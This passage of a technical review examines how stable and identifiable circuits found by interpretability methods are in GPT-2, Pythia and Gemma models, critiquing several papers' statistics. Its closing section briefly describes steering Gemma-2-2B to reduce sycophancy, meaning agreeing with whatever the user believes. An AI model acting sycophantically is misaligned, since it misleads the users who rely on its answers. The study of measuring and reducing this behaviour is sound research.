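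Experiments are needed to show whether CEAP's circuits are more stable, because effects in a real network do not simply add up and more accurate scores do not necessarily vary less between samples. Wu and colleagues tested this on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues and keeping the templates separate. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each sample. Each method's four circuits gave six pairwise indices at each circuit size. CEAP's indices were higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's.

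They show the gain only as curves, without an overall figure, and six indices from four circuits are little evidence for any one comparison. CEAP was also not consistently more faithful. One reason they give is that once the excluded edges carry corrupted values, the activations no longer follow the path along which either method scored the edges. CEAP is still an easy improvement, since it is at least as stable and takes similar compute. Both methods used 200 steps here, far more than the usual five from Hanna and colleagues. CEAP cannot remove the variation in the exact effects, and since the comparison was within templates, it doesn't show how much CEAP would raise the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found.

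### One task, several circuits

Wu and colleagues kept the templates separate because they had found that different templates can use different edges. They took 1,000 prompts for a task and searched for a circuit on each one separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. The templates fell into two groups: circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The high overlap within groups rules out the objection that circuits from single prompts are too noisy to compare.

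The grammar may explain part of this. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb must agree with a noun near the start, so attention heads must carry the information forward. In a pattern such as "The teachers the parents", the verb must agree with the last noun, which is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. The two prompts in the failed transfer described earlier, where one prompt's circuit reversed the model's preference on the other, follow these two patterns. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges.

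Wu and colleagues measured something different from Méloux and colleagues, so this result does not necessarily contradict the latter's paraphrase figure of 0.80. Wu and colleagues cite the Méloux study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, although paraphrasing gave the most stable circuits in that study.

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues describe the clearest split. The paraphrases may also have stayed closer to the original wording than the 15 patterns are to each other. The circuits have tens of edges in most of Méloux and colleagues' searches, but hundreds or thousands in Wu and colleagues' study. Even with 6,000 edges, a fifth of the model, the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had not reached Wu and colleagues' target faithfulness.

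The unit of comparison probably matters most. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on edges 1 to 10 and the other half on edges 11 to 20, each with an effect of 1. All 20 edges then score about 0.5 when averaged over the dataset. Every new dataset with the same mixture gives the same 20 edges, so the index between datasets is 1. Two prompts from different halves share no edges, so their index is 0. A dataset-level circuit can therefore be perfectly stable even if no single prompt uses all of it.

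Other studies find that circuits depend on the template to varying degrees. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a different discovery method on IOI and compares sentences where the repeated name comes first in the opening pair with sentences where it comes second. In GPT-2 small, the name mover in layer 9 receives quite different signals in the two cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the circuits EAP-IG finds on one variant of a task often fail on another.

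In the study of rating tasks, rewording the instruction did little, but also renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the index by a further 0.10 to 0.25. Whole heads may be more stable than edges. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two prompting styles shared on average 73% of the heads it identifies as representing the task. (Circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism, which takes other tests to decide.)

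Wu and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they argue that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their thirty agreement templates formed two clearly separated groups, so even countless templates might need only a handful of circuits. Greater-Than is harder to cover with a short list of circuits, because its templates 1 to 9 formed a continuum without clear groups. Researchers reporting a circuit should therefore search each template separately, compare the indices within and between templates, and then test the circuit on a template not used in the search.

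### Weight-sparse models

If templates use separate circuits because the model has room for redundant ones, a model with less room might have to merge them. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gao and colleagues' 2025 code models, which are small and have mostly weights of exactly zero. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit had about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an expected Jaccard index of 0.03. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates.

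| Non-zero weights | Quotation marks | else / elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 7.4 million | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 1.9 million | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of non-zero weights falls. But the fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights, since they predict text about equally well. In that comparison, sparsity lowered the overlap for quotation marks and left it unchanged for else and elif.

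The rise in overlap within the sparse models is also ambiguous, because the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose by about as much as the overlap between quotation-mark templates. The sparser models may reuse the same few components for everything, which would increase the overlap without merging any algorithms. Making the activations sparse as well as the weights reduced the overlap between templates on both tasks, to between 0.21 and 0.26 for quotation marks. Those figures are less certain because these models switch activations on and off abruptly, and conductance doesn't count the effect of such jumps.

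## Putting an uncertainty on each edge

Repeated searches for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shared about 80% of their edges, but this average does not show which edges vary. To report a dependable core, a researcher has to assess each edge separately.

### Inclusion frequency

An edge's inclusion frequency is the share of repeated discovery runs that select it. If 93 of 100 bootstrap runs select an edge, its inclusion frequency is 0.93. The bootstrap already saves every circuit, so counting takes almost no extra compute.

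The frequency depends on how far the edge's average score is from the cut-off, relative to the noise in that average. The table assumes a cut-off of 0.100, standard errors of 5% of the mean, and roughly normal errors.

| True mean score | Standard error | Inclusion frequency over new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 0.110 | 0.0055 | 0.97 |
| 0.101 | 0.0051 | 0.58 |
| 0.099 | 0.0050 | 0.42 |
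| 0.090 | 0.0045 | 0.01 |

A bootstrap only approximates these frequencies, because it resamples one dataset whose average may already be too high or too low. Suppose an edge's true mean is exactly 0.100. New datasets would select it half the time, but its bootstrap frequency is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. So about one such edge in ten will reach 0.9 by chance, and resampling the same prompts more times won't change that.

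Another option is to put an interval on the edge's score. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap resamples. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some resamples and negative in others, so the data did not settle whether those edges help or hurt. The researchers then dropped every edge whose interval did not lie entirely on one side of a threshold:

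interval = mean ± 1.96 · SD / √(number of resamples)

This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation (SD) of an average across bootstrap resamples already estimates its standard error, so there is no reason to divide it by the square root of the number of resamples. If an edge has a mean of 0.02 and an SD of 0.03, the usual interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the edge's sign is uncertain. With ten resamples, the formula instead gives 0.001 to 0.039, which makes the edge look reliably positive. Adding resamples would narrow the interval further without adding evidence.

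The filter still helped with one of the two goals that *MIB* separates. On the validation sets it raised CPR, the score for finding parts that help with a task, in all six combinations of model and task. It worsened CMD, the score for reproducing the model, in four of the six. (For effects measured by real patching, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that stay valid even if the researcher checks the results while the experiment is running.)

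### Stability selection

Inclusion frequency comes from stability selection, a statistical method for picking a few relevant variables out of thousands (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008, *Stability Selection*). The method draws a random half of the data without replacement, runs any selection method on it, and repeats this about 100 times. It then keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

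"Stability Selection" includes an example that resembles circuit discovery. The paper infers a network among 160 genes, with 12,720 possible edges, and sets stability selection to allow at most 30 false edges on average. As a check, it shuffles each gene's measurements independently, which removes every real connection. On the shuffled data, the underlying method alone still draws many edges, while stability selection returns very few or none.

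Their limit on false edges comes from a theorem:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

Here p is the number of candidate edges and q is the average number that one search selects. With 10,000 candidates, 500 selected and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 250,000 / (0.8 · 10,000), or about 31.

If the search does no worse than guessing and treats all irrelevant edges alike, it selects a given irrelevant edge at most 500/10,000 = 5% of the time. Two searches on separate halves of the data both select it at most 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. An edge with a selection frequency of 0.9 is missed by 10% of searches, which can affect at most 20% of pairs, so both searches must select it in at least 80% of pairs. For an irrelevant edge, where the average rate is at most 0.25%, the probability of reaching 80% is at most 0.0025/0.8, or about 0.3%. Over 10,000 edges, the expected number of irrelevant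 edges that reach a frequency of 0.9 is therefore at most about 31.

| Candidate edges p | Selected per search q | Threshold π | Expected false edges, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.6 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.9 | 31 |
| 32,491 (GPT-2 small) | 2,000 | 0.9 | 154 |
| 32,491 | 500 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 32,491 | 161 | 0.9 | 1 |

Whether 31 false edges is acceptable depends on how many edges pass. If 300 reach the threshold, about a tenth of them may be false, but if only 40 do, the bound is almost useless. Selecting fewer edges per search lowers q and tightens the bound, but may leave out part of the circuit. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include every relevant variable. With q at 161, at most 178 edges can reach a frequency of 0.9, and many published circuits have more edges than that. If a researcher tries several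 cut-offs and keeps any edge that is stable at one of them, q must count every edge selected at any cut-off.

The theorem's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every irrelevant edge is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than they would like, though the bound held up well on their real data. The assumption is doubtful for transformers, where some heads are highly active on any text and the pruning rules remove connected edges together.

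A false edge is also hard to define, because nearly every edge in a transformer has some small effect, whereas an irrelevant variable in a regression has a true coefficient of exactly zero. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids this problem by counting edges that the search would rarely select, instead of false edges. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), the revised bounds don't require exchangeability or a search that beats random guessing. In the example with 10,000 edges, the guarantee becomes that, of the edges the search selects on fewer than 5% of half-size datasets, at most 31 on average will reach a frequency of 0.9. This covers how the search behaves on new prompts, but not whether the model uses the edges the search favours.

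### Many thresholds, one graph

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies the pruning threshold. It starts from an attribution graph, which describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Most nodes in this graph are features learned by a separately trained network called a cross-layer transcoder, rather than heads and MLP blocks. Each edge has a weight that measures the direct effect of one feature on another.

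CIRCUS prunes the same graph under many settings. Each setting has a threshold for nodes and one for edges, which determine how much of the total influence to keep. CIRCUS then groups the edges by the share of settings they survive. Core edges survive every setting, contingent edges survive at least half but not all, and "noise" edges survive fewer than half.

The core adds no information when the settings are nested, meaning that each keeps all the edges kept by stricter ones. For example, if three settings keep the edges {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, the core is {a}, the same as the strictest setting's result. Parekh therefore crosses the thresholds, combining strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse. Two such settings might keep {a, b} and {a, c}, whose core {a} is not the result of either setting. With three nested settings, the core matched the result of a single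 setting on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. With nine crossed settings, it did so on 8 of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

Parekh reports a core of 625 edges, about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings, which has roughly 25,000. But the paper's appendix attributes those 625 edges to the three nested settings. The 40-fold reduction therefore compares the strictest setting with the loosest, and running the strictest setting alone would have produced the same core.

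The causal test has a similar problem. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer.

| Nodes patched | Shift towards the copied answer |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Core | 19.4 |
| Random, same number | 6.8 |
| Matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |

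The core clearly matters more than either control. However, the appendix lists the same gap of 17.8 between core and matched nodes under the three-setting analysis, so these nodes probably also came from the strictest setting. The matched nodes also did worse than random ones, which is odd because matching on influence should produce a tougher control. The comparison with random nodes is safer to rely on.

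The evidence for crossed settings is more mixed. One test compared the core's share of the graph's total edge weight with that of an equal number of random edges from the union. With nine settings, the core's share was larger on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts. With five settings, it was larger on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts. In the three-setting analysis, an edge's stability also correlated only weakly with the estimated effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29).

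Parekh compares the frequencies to posterior probabilities but says they are not posteriors and hold only for the chosen family of settings. For example, an edge that survives all five of a researcher's settings has a frequency of 1.0. If the researcher adds five stricter settings and the edge fails them all, its frequency drops to 0.5, although the researcher has learned nothing new about the model.

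### Deleting prompts and abstaining

Anani and colleagues vary the data to try to guarantee that small edits to the dataset will not change the circuit. They delete each prompt independently with probability p_del, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method includes an edge if the share of runs with it is reliably above a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share of runs without it is reliably above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

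The statistical test for "reliably" is strict because it corrects for the number of edges. With τ at 0.95 and GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, an edge needs about 98% of the votes. When the scores from each example were saved, 1,000 runs on an image model took only 2.4 times as long as a single search.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. With probability p_del^r, a run deletes all r of them, and then the replacement makes no difference. Only the remaining runs can change, so an edge's inclusion frequency can fall by at most 1 − p_del^r. An edge that starts above τ stays above one half if

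τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5, or p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

Taking logarithms and rounding down gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits the guarantee covers:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the ratio is 0.598/0.511 = 1.17, which rounds down to a radius of 1. A radius of 5 requires a p_del of at least 0.55^(1/5), or about 0.89. At p_del = 0.99, the radius is 59.

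Anani and colleagues state that within this radius the decision about each certified edge stays the same, and that the circuit "provably remains unchanged". Their proof shows only that a majority of runs would still include the edge. To stay in the circuit after an edit, the edge also needs a frequency above τ. For example, when p_del is 0.6, replacing one prompt could lower an edge's frequency from 0.96 to 0.56. That is still a majority but far below 0.95, so the method would abstain and the edge would drop out.

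Securing the decision itself requires the frequency to stay above τ. Even for an edge that every run selects, the argument above then gives at most

r = ⌊ log τ / log p_del ⌋

This is 0 for τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, and 5 instead of 59 when p_del is 0.99. The proof does guarantee that an edit within the claimed radius cannot move an edge from "in" to "out" or back, but two certified circuits can still differ in which edges the method abstains on.

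The table shows results for GPT-2 small, with circuits found using EAP-IG. Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit's top word is correct, and circuit size is the percentage of the model's edges in the circuit at its highest accuracy. The shifted prompts contain added distractions. The last column uses the stricter formula.

| Task and test prompts | Size, EAP-IG | Size, certified | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Claimed radius | Limit for the decision itself |
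|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, similar | 30.0% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% | 9 | 2 |
| IOI-Hard, similar | 20.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 42 | 16 |
| Greater-Than, similar | 4.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 10 |
| IOI, shifted | 80.0% | 48.7% | 99% | 100% | 8 | 3 |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 30.0% | 29.7% | 85% | 91% | 42 | 16 |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 59 | 5 |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate in every case. Part of this advantage may come from tuning. For each row, Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test prompts, breaking ties in favor of the smallest circuit. Accuracy is also easier to achieve than faithfulness.

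The larger radii have another problem. Each language dataset had only 100 prompts, so with p_del at 0.99 a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Anani and colleagues do not explain how they handle empty runs. If these counted as votes for an empty circuit, no edge could get more than about 63% of the votes, so they presumably did something else. If they redrew the empty runs, the deletions would no longer follow the distribution that the proof assumes. Repeating the derivation for non-empty runs lowers the radius of 59 to about 33, even for the majority vote.

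Heavy deletion also changes which circuit the method looks for, because most non-empty runs use only one prompt. In the invented dataset, half the prompts rely on edges 1 to 10 and the other half on edges 11 to 20. Nearly every run finds all 20 edges if it keeps half the prompts, but if each run keeps only one, every edge gets about half the votes and the method abstains on all 20. A high deletion rate therefore favours edges that almost every prompt uses, which may be why these circuits performed well on the shifted prompts.

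On image models, Anani and colleagues separated the effect of the threshold from that of averaging by comparing certified circuits with a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs. The certified circuits were clearly more accurate. The paper does not report this comparison for GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds and got an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The seeds changed only which images each run deleted, so this result shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a stable vote on one dataset, but new images could still give a different circuit.

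### Consistently wrong

An inclusion frequency measures how consistently a method selects an edge across resamples, so a mistake the method makes on every sample will look certain. Plain EAP, for example, scores a saturated edge near zero on every prompt. The edge's inclusion frequency is therefore 0, and a vote over resamples would exclude it with apparent certainty, even if the edge matters.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the opposite error in a simulation. The data contained an irrelevant variable correlated with the relevant ones, and their selection method chose it on one subsample after another. They reduced the problem by also randomly varying how heavily the method penalised each variable in each run.

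The equivalent for circuits is to vary the corrupted prompts, the replacement values and the scoring rule along with the data. An edge that survives all of these changes deserves more trust than one that survives resampling alone. Few edges may pass, given how much Méloux and colleagues' circuits differed between configurations. Varying the settings can't correct an error that all the variants share. If every variant uses noising, for example, all of them will have trouble with OR circuits.

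An edge's inclusion frequency does not necessarily equal the probability that the edge belongs to the true circuit. The direct way to check is to run the method on a model whose circuit is known. *MIB* includes a model trained to implement a specified IOI circuit and uses it to test whether discovery methods rank the true edges above the others. A researcher could use the same model to test calibration by checking whether about 90% of the edges with an inclusion frequency near 0.9 belong to the true circuit.

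Statisticians who infer causal graphs already run such checks on simulated data. In *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025), edges in 500-node graphs were real more often than their estimated probabilities implied. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) reports that edges with middling probabilities were disproportionately false. In that paper, only about 2% of the 7,046 edges given a probability of 20% or less were real, but that is still about 140 missed edges. The same rate across GPT-2 small's graph would mean about 650 missed edges, more than many published circuits contain.

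### Distributions over circuits

A Bayesian method would assign a probability to each possible circuit C, given the data D:

P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C) · P(C)

The prior P(C) might favour small circuits, and the likelihood P(D | C) would measure how well the circuit accounts for the data. An edge's posterior probability is then the sum of the posterior probabilities of all circuits that contain it. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) lists bootstrapping among the ways to approximate such a posterior for causal graphs, but a bootstrap frequency includes no explicit prior or likelihood. No published method appears to return a posterior over a transformer's edges. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that researchers could adapt Bayesian structure learning to circuit discovery.

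*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing work. They studied a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals, and defined a probability distribution over masks. Each mask sets some of the units in one layer to zero. A mask is more probable if the network still gives correct answers when it is applied.

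If the likelihood were simply a mask's accuracy, a mask with 95% accuracy would be only 1.9 times as probable as one with 50%, and the distribution would be too flat to be useful. Nam and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy a with the odds a/(1 − a), which raises the ratio to 19. The results then agreed better with other measures, but the change also means that the modeller chose how much certainty the distribution shows.

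The prior treats all masks as equally likely. A necessary unit then has a probability near 1 of staying active, a harmful unit has a probability near 0, and an irrelevant unit has a probability of 0.5. Applied unchanged to GPT-2 small, this prior would keep about half of the irrelevant edges in a typical mask. A prior with a 1% chance of including each edge would instead give irrelevant edges a probability of 1%. Because the probabilities depend on the prior, a paper reporting them would need to state which prior it used.

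The main advantage of a distribution over whole circuits is that it can represent alternatives. In an OR circuit with edges A and B, three masks preserve the behaviour: keeping both edges, only A, or only B. If these masks are equally probable, each edge has a 2/3 probability of being present, while the probability that at least one is present is 1. Taken separately, the edge probabilities make both edges look doubtful, even though the behaviour always needs at least one of them.

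Researchers can recover some of this from ordinary repeated searches by using Meinshausen and Bühlmann's selection frequency, which is defined for sets of variables as well as single ones. Suppose two backup heads each appear in half of the circuits. If they never appear together, every circuit contains exactly one of them, and they are probably substitutes. If they always appear together, half of the circuits contain neither. Each head has an inclusion frequency of 0.5 in both cases, so it is worth saving the complete circuits as well as the counts.

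## Deciding whether two different circuits are the same mechanism

Counting how often two heads appear together can't confirm that they are substitutes. Low overlap between circuits has at least three possible causes. The search may be noisy, so that changing a few prompts changes which edges pass the cut-off. The model may have several routes that do the same job, and each search keeps only one of them. Or the model may compute the answer in two different ways.

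### Tests that separate the explanations

A transfer test can compare a circuit found on IOI prompts where the repeated name comes first in the opening pair with one found on prompts where it comes second. The test runs each circuit on the other's prompts, with all edges outside the circuit corrupted. If both still work, either circuit is enough for both kinds of prompt. The test has to go in both directions because a large circuit that contains a small one can work on the small one's prompts while the small one fails on the large one's.

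A second test runs only the edges that the two circuits share. If these edges can perform the task alone, neither circuit needed its other edges. A failure is harder to interpret because, in an OR circuit, each search may keep a different route, so the shared edges include neither.

An interchange test copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In IOI, for example, the S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. If the model encodes this signal the same way on both kinds of prompt, copying it from one run to the other should change the name it outputs as predicted. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

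| Test | Noisy search | Interchangeable routes | Different computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on one kind of prompt | Overlap as low as between kinds | Overlap may be just as low | Overlap higher than between kinds |
| Add more prompts | Overlap rises | Overlap may stay low | Overlap between kinds stays low |
| Run each circuit on the other's prompts | Both work | Both work | At least one fails |
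| Run the shared edges alone | Usually work | May fail | Fail |
| Swap internal activations | Output changes as predicted | As predicted, if the routes encode information alike | Often not as predicted |

A researcher who finds no difference between two circuits also needs a positive control: a model known to use two mechanisms. If the same tests detect no difference in that model, they are too weak to support the conclusion that the two circuits are the same mechanism.

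### Several explanations that fit perfectly

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a good explanation leave only one candidate. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate, on logical functions such as exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, giving 18 connections and 2^18, or 262,144, possible subsets of them. One more neuron in each hidden layer would make 28 connections and 268 million subsets.

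They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave the right answer on every input, then listed the logic gates each circuit's neurons could represent. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its steps with an IIA of 1. Neither direction gave a unique answer. They found several perfect circuits, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, several perfectly matching algorithms, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fitted.

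An even smaller, invented network shows how this can happen. It has inputs a and b and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers 1 if the output is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two interpretations of the network fit every input. In one, h₁ detects that at least one input is 1, h₂ detects that both are, and the network outputs 1 if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. In the other, an h₁ of 1 means "yes" and an h₁ of 0 or 2 means "no", so h₁ has already computed XOR and the output copies it.

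An interchange test rules out the second interpretation. If we run the network with both inputs at 0 but copy in h₁ = 2 from a run with both inputs at 1, the output becomes 2, which counts as an answer of 1. The first interpretation predicts this answer, while the second predicts 0. Interchange tests can therefore rule out explanations that ordinary inputs can't, although Méloux and colleagues still found several that passed every interchange test.

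Redundancy adds candidate circuits. Suppose the network contains several copies of each neuron, and ablation sets a neuron to zero. A circuit then gives the right answer on every input if it keeps at least one copy of h₁ and at least as many copies of h₂ as of h₁.

| Copies of each neuron | Possible circuits | Perfect circuits | Perfect circuits of the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
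| 2 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 34 | 9 |
| 4 | 256 | 147 | 16 |

The mechanism is non-identifiable here even without noise. The table covers every possible input and contains no estimates, so more data can't rule out any of the 147 circuits. Even if we keep only the smallest circuits, 16 remain. A search that always breaks ties the same way would return the same one of these every time, with a Jaccard index of 1, so a stable circuit isn't necessarily unique. Instability alone doesn't prove non-identifiability either. The evidence is stronger if the overlap between circuits stays low as the researcher adds prompts and replaces estimated scores with exact patching, while the different circuits keep passing the same tests.

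Méloux and colleagues say that a non-unique explanation may be good enough for prediction or control, but they also discuss stricter criteria for anyone who needs a unique one.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in those small networks grew sharply with network size. They looked for the same problem in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words.

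The experiment varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. Four frequency bands had 703 words each, matched for length, and a control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to word frequency. Running ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of the five models produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other bands | IIA between bands |
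|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 0.466 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 0.962 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 0.984 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 0.985 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 0.972 |

(Pythia-70M is poor at the task even without ablation, so its results say less.)

Much of the structural difference between circuits is noise. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample of prompts from the same band, its accuracy hardly changed. Even on other bands, circuits lost at most three percentage points on average.

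The loss in one direction is larger than this average. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. A replication on subject–verb agreement supports their explanation, since the circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, the smaller circuits in Pythia-1.4B can't replace the larger ones without losing accuracy on the rarer words.

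#### The shared core

Edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B, so they were not enough for the task. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

Redundancy or noise could produce this pattern. If each search has an 80% chance of keeping a useful edge, and the searches are independent, the edge appears in all five circuits only 33% of the time but in at least three of them 94% of the time. The strict core, which keeps only what all five circuits share, would therefore discard many useful edges. What remains fits the known copying mechanism, in which one head stores which word came before and an induction head uses that information to find the word to copy. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern belonged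 to the strict core.

The evidence about edges unique to one band is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and report that adding them to the strict core helped other bands 81–97% as much as the edges' own band. But in all five models, the reported gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit (both are 0.76 in Pythia-1.4B, for example). They therefore seem to have added every edge outside the strict core, including edges shared by up to four conditions, which would be expected to help other bands. This problem doesn't affect the whole-circuit accuracies in the table.

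#### Swapping activations between bands

For the interchange test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within one.

However, the reported figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was the last or second-to-last. The residual stream probably already contains the answer there, so copying the stream would work no matter how the model had computed the answer. The result shows that the bands represent the answer alike, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it by the same steps. Copying an earlier signal, such as the one that determines where an induction head attends, would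 test this more directly.

#### The positive control

Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a test case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the table lookup.

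The same discovery and transfer tests clearly separated the two mechanisms in all six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy compared with the circuit's own prompts | About 100% | About 58% |

The scoring compares the two rules' answers with each other, so 58% is close to guessing. The control shows that these tests can detect a large difference, but not that they would detect a subtle one in a pretrained model. It also didn't include the interchange test.

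#### How small a difference could they detect?

The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6–2.9 points and were statistically significant in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remainder to their use of corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and wasn't significant with mean ablation. Neither result is strong evidence for this. Zero ablation left models of at least 410 million parameters near chance, so there was little performance to compare. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger, at about 5–7 points, but too uncertain to be significant. There may still be a small real difference between bands.

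Their circuits also treat each edge as a single unit across all token positions, so the transfer test can't detect when two bands use the same edge at different positions.

#### Why the level of evaluation matters

Source-level evaluation inflated accuracy most for the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, by 85 percentage points over an edge-level accuracy of only about 12%. Almost any circuit that includes the right components could therefore pass a transfer test at source level.

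The agreement replication gave broadly similar results, although Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't repeat the interchange or source-level tests for it. Circuits transferred well between bands, and edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage (1.9 points) on a circuit's own band.

Together, the transfer and shared-core results make separate mechanisms for rare and common words unlikely, at least for copying in Pythia. They don't establish that the model itself contains several independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that establishing this would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

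### Different circuits, similar steering vectors

Circuits with different edges can also have similar practical effects. *CircuitSteer* builds circuits from features, which are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns in a model's activations. It connects two features in successive autoencoder layers if they are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions.

Its resampling test on Gemma-2-2B used two random seeds and covered toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes):

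| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour's score | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

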